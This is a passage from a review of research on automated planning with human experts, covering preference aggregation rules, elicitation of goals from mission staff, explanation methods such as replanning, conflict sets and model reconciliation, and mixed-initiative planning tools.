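Morris and colleagues introduce a fourth rule, which they call stratified egalitarian. It uses a threshold that they compare to a poverty line. One plan beats another if, for some threshold, it meets three conditions:

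- It raises at least one score that was below the threshold.
- It doesn't lower any other score that was below the threshold.
- It doesn't push any score that was at or above the threshold below it.

With a threshold of 3, B beats C because the reading's score rises from 2 to 5, while the other two scores fall but stay well above 3. With a threshold of 6, B also beats A, so the rule selects B.

In the paper's example, a rover takes two measurements, one lasting 3 time units and the other 1. The rover's computer must be on during each measurement but should be on as briefly as possible. Under the weakest-link rule, the longer measurement alone determines the score, so leaving the computer on for 3 units during the shorter one makes no difference. Morris and colleagues analyse an algorithm that makes the lowest score as high as possible, fixes the times responsible for it and repeats the process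 for the remaining preferences. On the second pass, it cuts the computer's time for the shorter measurement to 1. They prove that this algorithm finds exactly the plans that are best under the stratified egalitarian rule.

They also show how to find the best utilitarian plan efficiently for a useful class of preferences, such as those whose scores fall steadily as an activity moves away from its ideal time. But that method gives one fixed time for each event, whereas the other algorithm gives ranges of times, which help when an activity runs late. They had started testing how well the more flexible plans scored on the utilitarian measure, but the results were too preliminary to report.

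Choosing between B and C means deciding what is fair to the scientists, and the person who decides may be a programmer who has never met them. All the rules except Pareto also treat a 5 from one scientist as equal to a 5 from another, which gives scientists a reason to exaggerate. A scientist can gain under the utilitarian rule by giving extreme scores, and under the weakest-link rule by giving very low scores to every time except her favourite.

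### Preferences that appear only with the plan

Smith thinks scientists often can't score their options in advance, though these rules assume they can. In his account of rover planning, scientists look at possible plans and add constraints to keep or change particular parts. They generally don't choose one whole plan over another, so software that only let them rank plans would miss much of their input.

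He compares this to example critiquing, in which people express their preferences by criticising examples. He thinks asking scientists directly about their preferences would probably annoy them and take a long time to produce anything useful.

A preference might appear late because someone didn't think to mention it or because they hadn't formed it yet. The geologist in the four-request example already wanted the drive, but it didn't occur to her to say so. A good checklist could have caught that. But suppose the planner then returns a plan with the drive and the spectrometer reading, and an atmospheric scientist notices that this would be the third day in a row without images. She may not have had a view on how many days without images were too many until she saw that plan, in which case no checklist could have recorded it beforehand.

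Smith writes that scientists may be unaware of some of their preferences, and that their preferences change as they make discoveries and depend heavily on the rover's condition, its resources and the other goals under consideration. Weights that were right when scientists set them may therefore be wrong a few days later.

If people work out what they want by looking at plans, they need to see plans that differ in important ways. The team would learn very little from twenty plans that differ only in whether the panorama starts at 11:05 or 11:10. Smith suggests that the planner should generate alternatives from different assumptions about how much each goal is worth and how much energy each action will use. For the four-request rover, it might generate one plan on the assumption that the drive is worth the most and another on the assumption that the images are. Smith presents generating such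 alternatives as a problem for other researchers to solve.

Smith wrote the paper to challenge his field. He doesn't report a study, but he thanks colleagues who had worked on rover planning for their observations. Later interviews with rover staff support his main point.

### Knowledge spread over a team

In *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who helped run NASA's Mars rovers. All ten had worked on Curiosity, and six had also worked on Perseverance. The researchers wanted to know how operators communicate their intentions to one another, because future spacecraft will make more decisions on board and will need the same information.

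Planning on these missions starts with milestones for the next two or three months. Staff then draw up a plan for the next three to five Martian days, and finally a detailed one that usually covers a single day. Scientists begin with only rough estimates of what they could observe and what resources they will have. As new data arrive and the engineers run simulations, the limits become clearer and people negotiate over what to keep. Chan and colleagues conclude that scientists work out their own intentions gradually by talking with other scientists. They contrast this with planning research, which commonly assumes that people can state their intentions perfectly at the start.

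People who carry information between groups do much of the work. About 40% of the quotations the researchers collected concerned people who help scientists and engineers understand one another. Another 31% concerned those who keep the team within its limits and deadlines, and 28% concerned those who keep everyone up to date. The missions added some of these jobs months after operations began, once it became clear that the teams needed better coordination.

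One interviewee said they listened for requests that sounded slightly contradictory and raised them with the rest of the team. Another tried to predict arguments and propose compromises early, so everyone felt they were getting something. A third talked about "getting the temperature of the room", because a stressed team could affect the day's planning.

It is hard to see who on such a team could have typed in the goals. A scientist knows why she wants an observation, an engineer knows what resources it will take, and they only arrive at a compromise by talking. Some of the team's skill is also tacit, meaning that people can't state it as rules. One interviewee, for example, gave only the facts to a colleague who liked to make her own decisions and a recommendation to one who didn't.

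The discussion has a purpose besides producing a plan. One interviewee said that planning should give everybody a voice, so that they are happy with the result. If a planner returned the same plan without discussion, some people might object to it.

Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences are, and nine of the ten people worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Seven of them had coordinating roles, which probably increased the number of quotations about coordination. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how staff divide their time. The finding that intentions develop through many exchanges is better supported, since it fits both Smith's account and the way the missions organise their planning.

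### Facts too obvious to mention

A person can usually fill in the gaps in an incomplete request. If a flight controller tells an astronaut to remove a light from the outside of the space station, the controller doesn't have to add that the astronaut must first go to the light. A planner needs that condition in its domain model. Without it, a valid plan could have the astronaut remove the light while at the other end of the station.

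Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, worked on this problem for the International Space Station. Flight controllers had already written procedures for tasks such as spacewalks, but these left out information a planner needed, including each procedure's duration, the resources it used, the conditions that had to hold before it started and its effects. The controllers knew little or nothing about automated planning.

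An obvious approach would be to ask them which conditions must be true before a procedure can start. Bonasso and Boddy avoided such open questions and designed a series of narrow ones about location, possession and containment. For removing the light, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The controller selects the procedure and chooses its purpose from a list.
2. She selects the tool, a power grip tool.
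3. The software asks whether the astronaut should already have any items. She selects the tool and a storage bag.
4. It asks which people and objects need to be in the same place. She selects the astronaut and the light.
5. It asks whether the bag will contain anything at the end. She selects the light.
6. She enters a duration of 12 minutes and a short description.

The software can then write the action in PDDL or another planning language, so the controller never has to see the code or learn what a precondition is.

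The work also showed that describing a task in the natural way can put unnecessary steps in a plan. To retrieve a light, an astronaut picks up a bag, travels to the light and puts the light in the bag. A controller would naturally describe this as three steps. But if the domain model lists them as steps, every plan will include picking up a bag, even when the astronaut already has one. Bonasso and Boddy preferred to describe the first two as states to reach, namely having the bag and being at the light. The planner can then skip the first if it is already true, and can choose whether the astronaut reaches the light along the handrails or on the station's robotic arm. Someone who has never worked with planners would have little reason to think about the difference between steps and states.

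The developers were still programming this initial design, and the paper reports no test with flight controllers. The design also relied on procedures and a formal vocabulary for spacewalks that the team had spent a year building. The questions could not yet establish when a condition had to hold, so the software required every condition to be true at the start.

A more basic weakness of the narrow questions is that they cover only location, possession and containment, so they would miss a condition such as a light having to cool down before anyone touches it. Bonasso and Boddy expected their questions to become too restrictive as the models grew more complicated. Controllers would then have to edit the descriptions directly, with software to protect them from mistakes. The developers also planned to run a planner on the results and report failures to the controller, which might reveal a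 missing condition if its absence prevented a valid plan. But omitting the cooling time would make the planner too permissive, and it would keep producing plans that looked valid.

### Asking only when the planner is unsure

One response is to ask experts for preferences during planning instead of collecting them all in advance. In *Preference-Guided Planning*, Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018) built a planner that asks the expert only when none of its options is clearly best. They argue that preferences given in advance are often obvious, or concern situations the planner never reaches.

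Their planner repeatedly breaks large tasks into smaller ones, as a builder might divide a house into foundations, walls and a roof. There may be several ways to divide each task. For each one, the planner works a few steps ahead and calculates a score:

score = 1/*L* + 1/*D* + *A*

*L* is the length of the plan so far and *D* is the number of goals still to reach, so short plans that get close to the goal score well. *A* is the number of the expert's earlier preferences for that option minus the number against it. The planner converts the scores into probabilities and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It prompts the expert when the entropy is high, as when three options are equally likely, and carries on when the entropy is low, as when one of the three has a probability of 95%.

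In one example, the planner has to clear the blocks on top of another block and has three ways to start. The expert replies that the planner should put blocks on the table if there is space, rather than stack them elsewhere. The planner can reuse this answer whenever the same situation arises.

Das and colleagues tested the method on 12 sets of standard planning problems, including one about rovers, with ten minutes for each set. It solved more problems than planners that received the preferences in advance, asked at random or used no preferences, and its plans were shorter on average. When a preference applied, it changed the planner's decision 86.88% of the time, compared with 77.17% for preferences given in advance. The advantage was about 21 percentage points for a card game, but only one point for three of the other problem sets.

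The researchers acted as the expert themselves. They knew how the planner worked and what a helpful answer would look like, so the results show that well-timed advice can improve the search, but not that a geologist could give it. The planner also accepts the expert's answers without checking them.

A bigger difficulty in using this method to find out what experts want is that the preferences it collects guide the search and do not define the best plan, as Das and colleagues state. The planner is unsure only about how to reach its goals efficiently. Suppose the four-request rover is told to complete as many requests as possible with the least energy. The spectrometer reading and the images are clearly the best pair by that measure, so a planner that asks only when its options score about equally would not ask about the drive, even if its objective function were wrong.

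### Adding constraints to a drone plan

Another approach is to let people correct a plan after they have seen it. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, gave 24 people six tasks in which several drones had to photograph ships, visit friendly sites and sometimes deliver supplies. Each task came with a plan from an automated planner and a piece of new information that the planner could not represent. In one task, fog covered part of the map, but the domain model had no concept of fog, so nobody could simply tell the planner to avoid it.

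The participants drew up a better plan by hand, then wrote in ordinary English what they would tell the planner to get that plan. The researchers translated these instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, at some point, or until something else happens. Software might eventually do this translation. The planner then produced a new plan from the translated instructions.

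Singh and colleagues classed 32 of the 144 responses as control constraints, which tell a drone what to do step by step, for example to move to a particular cell and photograph a target there. The other 112 were declarative constraints, which describe a property of the plan, such as the second drone photographing both targets, and leave the details to the planner.

The researchers scored the plans with a separate model that included the new information. A plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference it met and 10 for each preferred order it kept, and lost one point for each action. On average, the new plans scored about 10% more than the originals, with gains of 6.7% to 12.9% on individual tasks. The constraints improved the plan in all but nine of the 144 cases, though the average score was still about 8% below the best possible.

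The fog task shows why declarative constraints can help. Many participants planned to photograph the target from a cell that left the drone three cells from its next stop. They told the planner only that the drone should not take the photograph in the fog, so the planner was free to find a place one cell from the next stop. Its plans scored slightly higher than the participants' own. On a task involving a hostile ship with missiles, the planner did worse than the participants because their constraints did not control the drones as they intended. Singh and colleagues believe participants could have corrected this if they had seen the new plans, which the study never showed them.

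According to the abstract, declarative constraints also produced plans less like the ones participants expected, which could harm trust. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The planner's version left out an average of 5.5 actions from the participants' own plans in the first three tasks and 6.5 in the last three, when participants used more declarative constraints. But the tasks themselves also differed, and the study found no significant overall difference between the two types of constraint. The concern is still reasonable, because someone who leaves the details to a planner should expect some she didn't choose. A TAP would then have to explain those details at an approval meeting.

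This approach deals well with some gaps in the input language, since people could work around the fog without changing the domain model. It helps less with knowing what a planner needs, because the researchers wrote all the formal constraints. They needed about 30 minutes for each participant's six tasks, which would be too slow for many real missions. The extra constraints also raised the average planning time from under a second to 55 seconds, and for one task it was more than five minutes. More than half of the participants had a qualification in computer science, so other people might find it harder to give usable instructions.

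### Changing the objective function during a mission

Operators could also change the scoring formula, or objective function, itself. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, explain that software for directing several unmanned vehicles typically uses variables and weights that its designers chose beforehand. Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, examined what happened when operators could modify the function in real time. They analysed two experiments with human operators and flew the system outdoors, where they could study the effects of uncertain conditions and vehicle failures, both of which can give an operator good reason to change her priorities during a mission.

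The approach suits people who discover their preferences by looking at plans. If all four of the rover's requests have a weight of 1 and the planner leaves out the drive, the geologist can raise the drive's weight to 2 and get a plan that includes it. This is easier than choosing between MEXAR's solving methods, because she understands what the weight refers to and doesn't need to know anything about the search.

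She can still misjudge what changing a weight will do. Raising the drive's weight from 1 to 2 changes the plan, but raising it from 2 to 50 has no further effect, because every plan that includes the drive already scores higher than every plan that doesn't. She also can't adjust a variable that the designers left out of the formula. If they gave her only one weight for each request, she couldn't directly tell the planner that the images depend on the spectrometer, and would have to find new misleading weights whenever the circumstances changed.

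None of these three approaches does much to help a team whose members disagree. Das and colleagues leave the use of several experts to future work, the drone study analysed each participant's instructions separately, and Clare and colleagues focused on one operator controlling many vehicles. On a rover mission, the geologist and the atmospheric scientist might want to move the same weight in opposite directions. Someone would have to settle the disagreement before the planner could start, either by choosing a rule for combining their preferences or by getting them to talk.

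## Why is it hard to see why a planner chose a plan, and what explanations have been built?

A team can settle its disagreements, enter every goal correctly and still be baffled by the plan it gets back. Its experts have to work out for themselves why the planner chose it, which can be hard even when the plan is correct.

### Reasons that don't appear in the plan

Some of a planner's choices are arbitrary. MAPGEN had to put the drive and the arm work in some order, so it picked one. If someone asks for as many of the four rover requests as possible, the planner has five equally good pairs and may return whichever it finds first. The printed plan doesn't show which choices are arbitrary and which matter, so an expert will naturally look for a reason even where there is none.

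Other choices make sense only because of something much later in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network didn't need the change until the evening peak, but by then demand would be so high that there would be no flexibility left to make it. An engineer reading through the afternoon's actions might well think the reversal was a mistake.

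A planner can also leave out a request because of a combination of things. The rover plan with the spectrometer reading and the images leaves out the panorama because all three don't fit together, even though the panorama would fit with either of the others alone. In real plans, such combinations can involve energy, time, instruments and positions together, and MAPGEN sometimes listed hundreds of conflicting constraints.

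The expert may also not realize that her model of the problem differs from the planner's. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, trace disagreements either to differences between the two models or to limits in the reasoning of the person or the planner. An engineer who thinks the drive needs 8 units of energy will be surprised by a plan that allows 6. A colleague who agrees on 6 but hasn't worked through the combinations may be just as surprised. Or the planner may have run out of time and returned a valid plan that isn't the best one. In each case, the expert sees only a plan she didn't expect, not the reason for it.

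### What people ask about a plan

According to Fox and colleagues, "Why is this action in the plan?" can mean two things. In a long plan, the person asking may only want to know which later action depends on this one. In a short plan, she can probably see that already, and is more likely to mean that she would have done something else.

In the second case she is asking a contrastive question, which has the form "why this rather than that?" Krarup and colleagues illustrate the idea with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he didn't give up robbery. An explanation of a plan can fail in the same way if the software compares the plan with a different alternative from the one she has in mind.

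"Why is there no plan?" is harder to answer than "Why didn't you do that?", which at least specifies an alternative. When there is no plan, the expert has nothing to compare an alternative with, and the software has to explain why every possible plan fails.

To find out which questions are common, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans from three planning problems. The participants asked 168 questions, including 157 "why" questions. The researchers classed 151 of the 168, or about 90%, as contrastive questions about a particular decision. In 75 of these, participants asked why the plan included an action. In another 35 they asked why it used one action rather than another, and in 17 why it left an action out. The remaining 24 concerned order or timing.

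The 90% figure depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the 75 questions about why an action was in the plan. They took the alternative to be a plan without that action, but some participants probably just wanted to know what the action was for. The other 76 contrastive questions, 45% of the total, have a more definite alternative.

Users' questions also change with experience. Krarup and colleagues mention a project that used a planner to automate drilling. At first, users mostly asked general questions to check that the domain model was correct. Once they trusted the model, they asked more about particular actions and their alternatives. A new user who objects to a plan may therefore need an explanation of the model before an explanation of the plan can help.

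Fouilhé and colleagues took their list of questions from an interview with people at a manufacturing company who would use a future planning system. These users wanted to know why a plan missed a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, and whether and how they could have it. They took "can I have this as well?" to mean without losing anything already in the plan. Many of these questions are about what to do next, like those the MAPGEN developers wanted their system to answer.

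Questions also come up while a plan is running. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater vehicle discovered that two points on its route were not connected after all. The plan did not use that connection until about 186 time units later, but the software could justify replanning immediately. It kept a record of the conditions that the remaining actions relied on, so it could identify both the condition that had changed and the later action that would fail.

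### Replanning with the expert's alternative

A natural way to answer a contrastive question is to try the alternative. In Krarup and colleagues' system, this works as follows:

1. The expert asks, for example, why the plan doesn't include the drive.
2. The software turns her alternative into a constraint, which in this case requires the drive.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning problem and runs the same planner again.
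4. It checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
5. It shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences highlighted.
6. She accepts one of them or asks another question about either.

The software can rule out or require an action without changing the planner. To rule out an action, it can remove that action from the ones available. To require an action, it can invent a fact that only that action makes true and add the fact to the goals.

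This would work well for the geologist with the four-request rover. If she requires the drive, the planner might return a plan with the drive and the spectrometer reading, which uses 9 units of energy instead of 6 and still completes two requests. She would see that the drive was possible and that the planner had no instruction to prefer it.

Fox and colleagues' own example, the twelve-line plan for two rovers, is less straightforward. Rover0 takes a rock sample at waypoint 0, and someone might ask why Rover1 doesn't take it instead. To answer this, the researchers removed the action from Rover0's options and replanned. Rover1 then did all the work, and the plan took about 63 time units instead of 53. The original choice was clearly better, but now the person has to work out why Rover0 does nothing in the new plan.

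The researchers next required Rover0 to do something. The planner sent it on one pointless drive and changed nothing else. They then required Rover0 to achieve a goal without taking the rock sample, and the planner could not find a plan.

The actual reason is in the problem description. Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries the camera that can take the required image. The rock sample is therefore the only useful job for Rover0, and giving it that job saves time. Fox and colleagues could explain this because they knew the problem. Someone who saw only the results of replanning would know the alternatives were worse but have to guess why.

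The new plan may also include the expert's suggestion in a useless way. If she insists on an action, the planner can add it, undo it immediately and carry on as before. Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner from returning to the state where the expert stepped in, but it could still return to the original plan by a longer route. Krarup and colleagues would like the suggested action to contribute to a goal, though they point out that an expert may want it for a purpose that the goals don't cover.

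Replanning doesn't require any knowledge of how the expert sees the problem, but she can only ask questions using the planner's vocabulary of actions and objects, so she can't ask about anything the domain model leaves out, such as the fog in the drone study.

Answering questions about a plan also takes computing time. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about 12 standard planning problems. They gave the planner three minutes to answer each question, or six for one of the harder problems. It found no plan in time for 86 questions. Otherwise, the median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds for each problem. The researchers also added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. With five minutes for each new plan, the planner handled all 12 constraints in 20 of the problems. Difficulties usually came from a single awkward constraint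 rather than the number of constraints.

On the harder problems, many of these random constraints led to better plans than the original. In the most extreme case, a constraint shortened a plan of about 256 time units by about 85. The constraint happened to steer the planner away from a poor part of the search, so it found a better plan that it had missed the first time. An expert who suspects that a better plan exists will therefore sometimes be right, and can prove it by replanning.

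Krarup and colleagues then tested their system with 20 volunteers, including students, engineers, software developers and a copywriter. The volunteers imagined working in a warehouse where two robots moved pallets, and asked questions about a short plan until they were satisfied. Half saw two plans with their differences and costs highlighted, while the other half saw only the plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating for the explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second.

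This is reasonable evidence that highlighting the differences helps, but people can be satisfied without understanding the plan, and the study did not test whether they could tell a good plan from a bad one. Some volunteers also wanted the rules behind the plan or the logic behind a particular action, which was missing from the two-rover example.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends replanning to systems in which quantities such as speed or water level change continuously. A user can ask why the plan doesn't replace one action with another, use an action fewer times or perform it before a certain time. If she asks whether a shorter plan exists, the software replans repeatedly, changing the limit on length each time, to find the best alternative it can. These answers only compare plans, so the user would still have to work out why the plans differ.

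### Conflict sets and correction sets

Replanning produces one alternative at a time. If the geologist requires the drive and gets a plan with the drive and the spectrometer reading but not the images, she can't tell whether every plan with the drive has to leave something out. Conflict sets can settle this because they account for every plan the domain model allows.

MAPGEN's conflict sets were lists of constraints. Fouilhé and colleagues define them using goals instead, which makes them shorter. A conflict set is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, and putting back any removed goal would make that impossible again.

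For the four-request rover, which has 10 units of energy, the conflict sets are easy to find. Each request fits by itself, and the only pair that doesn't fit is {panorama, drive}, so that is the first conflict set. Any group of three that includes both the panorama and the drive is impossible, but it isn't a conflict set because it contains a smaller one. That leaves two groups of three:

- {panorama, spectrometer, images}, which needs 11 units
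- {drive, spectrometer, images}, which needs 12 units

Both are conflict sets, because every pair within them fits. The group of all four requests contains smaller conflicts, so there are no others.

A correction set must contain at least one goal from each conflict set, so that dropping its goals breaks every conflict. Mathematicians call such a group a hitting set. The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets, which would miss at least one conflict if any goal were taken out of them. No goal belongs to all three conflict sets, so dropping just one is never enough. The table lists the pairs that work and the goals that each pair removes from each conflict.

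| Correction set | From {panorama, drive} | From {panorama, spectrometer, images} | From {drive, spectrometer, images} | What the rover can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama, drive | Both | Panorama | Drive | Spectrometer, images |
| Panorama, spectrometer | Panorama | Both | Spectrometer | Drive, images |
| Panorama, images | Panorama | Both | Images | Drive, spectrometer |
| Drive, spectrometer | Drive | Spectrometer | Both | Panorama, images |
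| Drive, images | Drive | Images | Both | Panorama, spectrometer |

The only other pair is the spectrometer reading and the images. Removing those leaves the panorama and the drive, which still conflict.

Fouilhé and colleagues use these conflict sets to answer questions about a particular plan. Suppose the plan includes the spectrometer reading and the images, and the geologist asks why it leaves out the drive. The software searches for conflict sets that contain only the drive and goals the plan already achieves. It finds {drive, spectrometer, images}, so the answer is that the plan can't include the drive as well as both the reading and the images.

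If she asks how to include the drive, the software takes the correction sets without the drive, {panorama, spectrometer} and {panorama, images}. The plan already lacks the panorama, so the software answers that she must give up either the spectrometer reading or the images.

These answers would correct her belief that the drive didn't fit. They would also help her tell a missing priority from an error in the domain model or a forgotten constraint. If the cause were a model error or a forgotten constraint, the drive would be a conflict set by itself. She would then learn that no plan could include it, but not which of the two was the cause.

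The sets contain only goals, so they leave out the physical cause of the conflict. The geologist would learn that one plan can't include the drive, the reading and the images, but not that the rover lacks the energy for all three or that two more units would be enough. The sets also don't show why the planner chose this pair over the other four, and in this case there was no good reason for the choice.

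Goals can cover how a plan is carried out as well as its results. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* gives an example with two delivery trucks, each with three units of fuel. Its 11 goals include delivering particular packages, using the same truck for two of them, and keeping the red truck off a certain road. These goals produce ten conflict sets. If a user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid the road, the software can show that avoiding it would force two of the packages into different trucks. Experts could enter some of their working habits as goals, but the software can only report conflicts between goals that someone has entered.

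The number of conflict sets and correction sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy and 20 requests that need one unit each. Any 11 requests form a conflict set, so there are 167,960 conflict sets. Any 10 form a correction set, so there are also 184,756 correction sets. An expert only needs to know that the rover can complete any 10 requests, but she is unlikely to work that out by reading the lists.

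Most real problems have more structure than this, but the lists can still be long. One of Fouilhé and colleagues' problems had 19 goals, 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. Calculating these sets took so long that the researchers did it before the experiment, so participants could not add their own goals. To confirm a conflict, the software must also prove that no plan exists, which is often much harder than finding one.

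*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* reports a test in which six planning researchers from one university group had up to ten attempts to find a high-scoring delivery plan. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after about six attempts on average. Of the other three, one gave up after five attempts, and two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Almost everyone began with an impossible set of goals, but the software could not yet explain why a set was impossible.

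The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish much, and all of them already knew this method of explanation. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a later study also found that people did better with these explanations than without any.

### Correcting the expert's model

Replanning and conflict sets won't help much if the expert misunderstands what the actions do. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a planner that explains itself only in terms of its own model is delivering a soliloquy. Their alternative, model reconciliation, looks for the smallest change to the person's model that would make the plan look right to them.

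One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to move a block to another room. It may topple over on the way unless it first uses its "tuck" action, which tucks in its arm and lowers its torso. It therefore plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about this danger would expect only the other three steps and wonder why the robot tucks.

The software represents both models as lists of simple statements, and for Fetch they differ in three places:

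- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot's model contains all three statements, none of which are in the person's. The software could explain all three, but the first is enough, because if the person learns that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's four-step plan becomes the shortest she can think of.

In mathematical terms, let *π* be the planner's plan and *M* the person's model after the explanation. The software looks for the fewest changes, all taken from the planner's model, for which

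*C*(*π*, *M*) = *C*\*(*M*)

*C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of the plan in the changed model, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the best plan in that model. A valid plan isn't enough, because the person could still think of one with a lower cost and wonder why the planner didn't choose it.

The shortest explanation may stop working when the person learns more about the planner's model. Suppose she later discovers that the robot must also lower its torso. She still thinks tucking affects only the arm, so she expects a separate step to lower the torso, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the model. For Fetch, it consists of the second and third statements.

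Finding these explanations can be slow. The software starts with the person's model, changes one statement at a time, and checks after each change whether the plan is now the best one. If the person's model differs from the planner's in ten places, there are 1,024 possible combinations of changes. On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

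How much shorter the explanations are depends on the problem. In tests on a rover domain with ten differences, one or two corrections were enough. In a delivery domain with five differences, the shortest explanation needed four or all five. Chakraborti and colleagues made the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model, and tested no people in this work.

The method also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the software has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) relaxes this a little by treating the person's model as an approximation, which the software might build from past interactions or which might even be empty. But rover scientists struggle to put their preferences into words, and nobody is likely to have a reliable formal record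 of everything they believe about the rover. The second assumption is that the person can plan as well as the planner. Someone who can't may have a perfectly accurate model and still not see why the plan is best.

A more serious problem for experts is that every correction moves the person towards the planner's model. If an engineer has good reason to think the drive uses 8 units of energy, the software would still correct her figure to 6. Chakraborti and colleagues say she could respond by asking for a change to the planner's model, but their algorithm doesn't look for errors in that model. They also warn that if corrections didn't have to come from the planner's model, software could produce a false explanation that made the plan look right.

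Later research did involve people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes user studies of three types of explanation: the shortest complete one, the full list of differences, and a list of only the differences that concern the plan's actions. A 2018 empirical study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argues that older methods mostly helped expert users debug a planner and were less suited to everyday situations. A geologist or flight dispatcher falls between these two cases, because she knows the work very well but doesn't want to debug the planner.

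### When the planner finds no plan

A planner that returns no plan may simply have run out of time, as may have happened with Krarup and colleagues' 86 unanswered questions, but the expert may conclude that what she wants is impossible. Fox and colleagues note that planners are generally poor at proving that no plan exists. Even when there is a proof, they consider it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument that a person could follow.

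*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) simplifies the problem and looks for a step that the plan would need but can never reach. In one example, a plan depends on a vehicle carrying three passengers, which new city regulations have made impossible. If a simplified version drops some conditions but still allows everything the full problem allows, anything impossible in the simplified version is also impossible in the full one. The expert can then consider one unreachable step instead of the whole search.

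The method also works when the expert's suggestion makes a solvable problem unsolvable. In the two-rover example, it might reveal that Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample, which replanning never showed.

For systems with continuous change, no method can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore uses bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether the system could reach the goal within a set limit. This can rule out a plan within the limit but not beyond it. To explain the failure, he looks for a smallest group of numerical conditions that cannot all hold, similar to a conflict set, and uses it to correct the person's model. He also divides an impossible task at points that any solution would have to pass through, so that he can focus the explanation on the part that fails.

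### Few tests with domain experts

Most of the people who have tested these explanations were not experts in the work being planned. Krarup and colleagues' volunteers only pretended to work in a warehouse, the six researchers were experts in planning rather than deliveries, and the 131 participants in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment were lay users. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* explains that people with real preferences about such plans are very difficult to recruit. Its test gave participants scores to maximise instead, even though the paper's premise is that people can't easily reduce their preferences to scores.

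Scores make it easy to measure who found the better plan, but they remove much of the difficulty that experts face. A participant who knows that one delivery is worth three points doesn't have to work out what she wants or defend her choice to a colleague whose request she dropped. The tests also used small problems. The warehouse plan had about a dozen actions, so participants could check most of it by reading.

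The main evidence from working experts so far comes from MAPGEN users, who found conflict sets useful for editing constraints but not for building plans. NASA later built a tool called Crosscheck to explain scheduling failures to the Perseverance rover's operators.

Lay volunteers are particularly poor subjects for testing model reconciliation. Someone who has never worked in a warehouse has no firm view on how long it takes to unload a pallet, so she will probably accept whatever figure the software gives her. An experienced manager might know that the figure is wrong.

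## Does it help if expert and planner build the plan together?

Mixed-initiative planning has two expected benefits. An expert who helps build a plan should need less explanation of it than one who sees only the result. The expert can also state preferences as each decision brings them to mind, instead of listing them all in advance.

Suppose the geologist with the four-request rover starts with an empty plan and adds the drive herself. The drive uses 6 of the 10 units of energy. She then asks the planner what else fits, and it lists the spectrometer reading or the atmospheric images, at 3 units each. She chooses the reading. The plan includes the drive although she never gave it a weight, and if a colleague asks about the panorama, she can tell him that it needed 5 units when only 4 were left.

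Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, collected papers from several groups working on how people and software can build plans together. In one paper, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens describe software that handles the enormous number of combinations while the user contributes what the model lacks. Some gaps are hard to foresee because modellers may forget a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it.

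Designers have divided the work in different ways, from software that completes an expert's outline to software that only criticises the plan.

### Sketches and advice

In *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches*, Karen Myers let users sketch part of a plan and had software complete it. A sketch can mix broad tasks with detailed ones. The software infers which goals the user might have had, then produces a complete plan for those goals that keeps to the sketch. For example, if an officer sketched only a night flight to a town hall and a second flight to a safe haven, the software might infer a hostage rescue and add the reconnaissance and the assault. It might also infer the wrong goal, so the officer would have to check the goal first. Myers applied a prototype to crisis planning.

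*PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) let a user sketch a plan, build one from templates, and give advice, meaning general guidelines that the finished plan should follow. The templates recorded standard procedures and earlier cases as networks of tasks, and the user could choose one for each task. The software found problems in the sketch, such as an action whose conditions did not hold, and proposed repairs. It also kept track of unfinished tasks and missing information.

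A user could tell PASSAT to disregard a constraint, perhaps because she had more recent information or thought the constraint was too strict for the situation. The rover staff had wanted something similar from MAPGEN. Overriding constraints also lets an expert act on her doubts about the domain model without waiting for a modeller to change it.

A user might advise the planner to avoid expensive forms of transport. Myers designed this kind of advice for people who don't know how the planner works. The software turns it into restrictions on the search, but it can do so only if a modeller has already labelled the templates as cheap or expensive. If nobody has labelled them by risk, the user can't ask for a low-risk plan.

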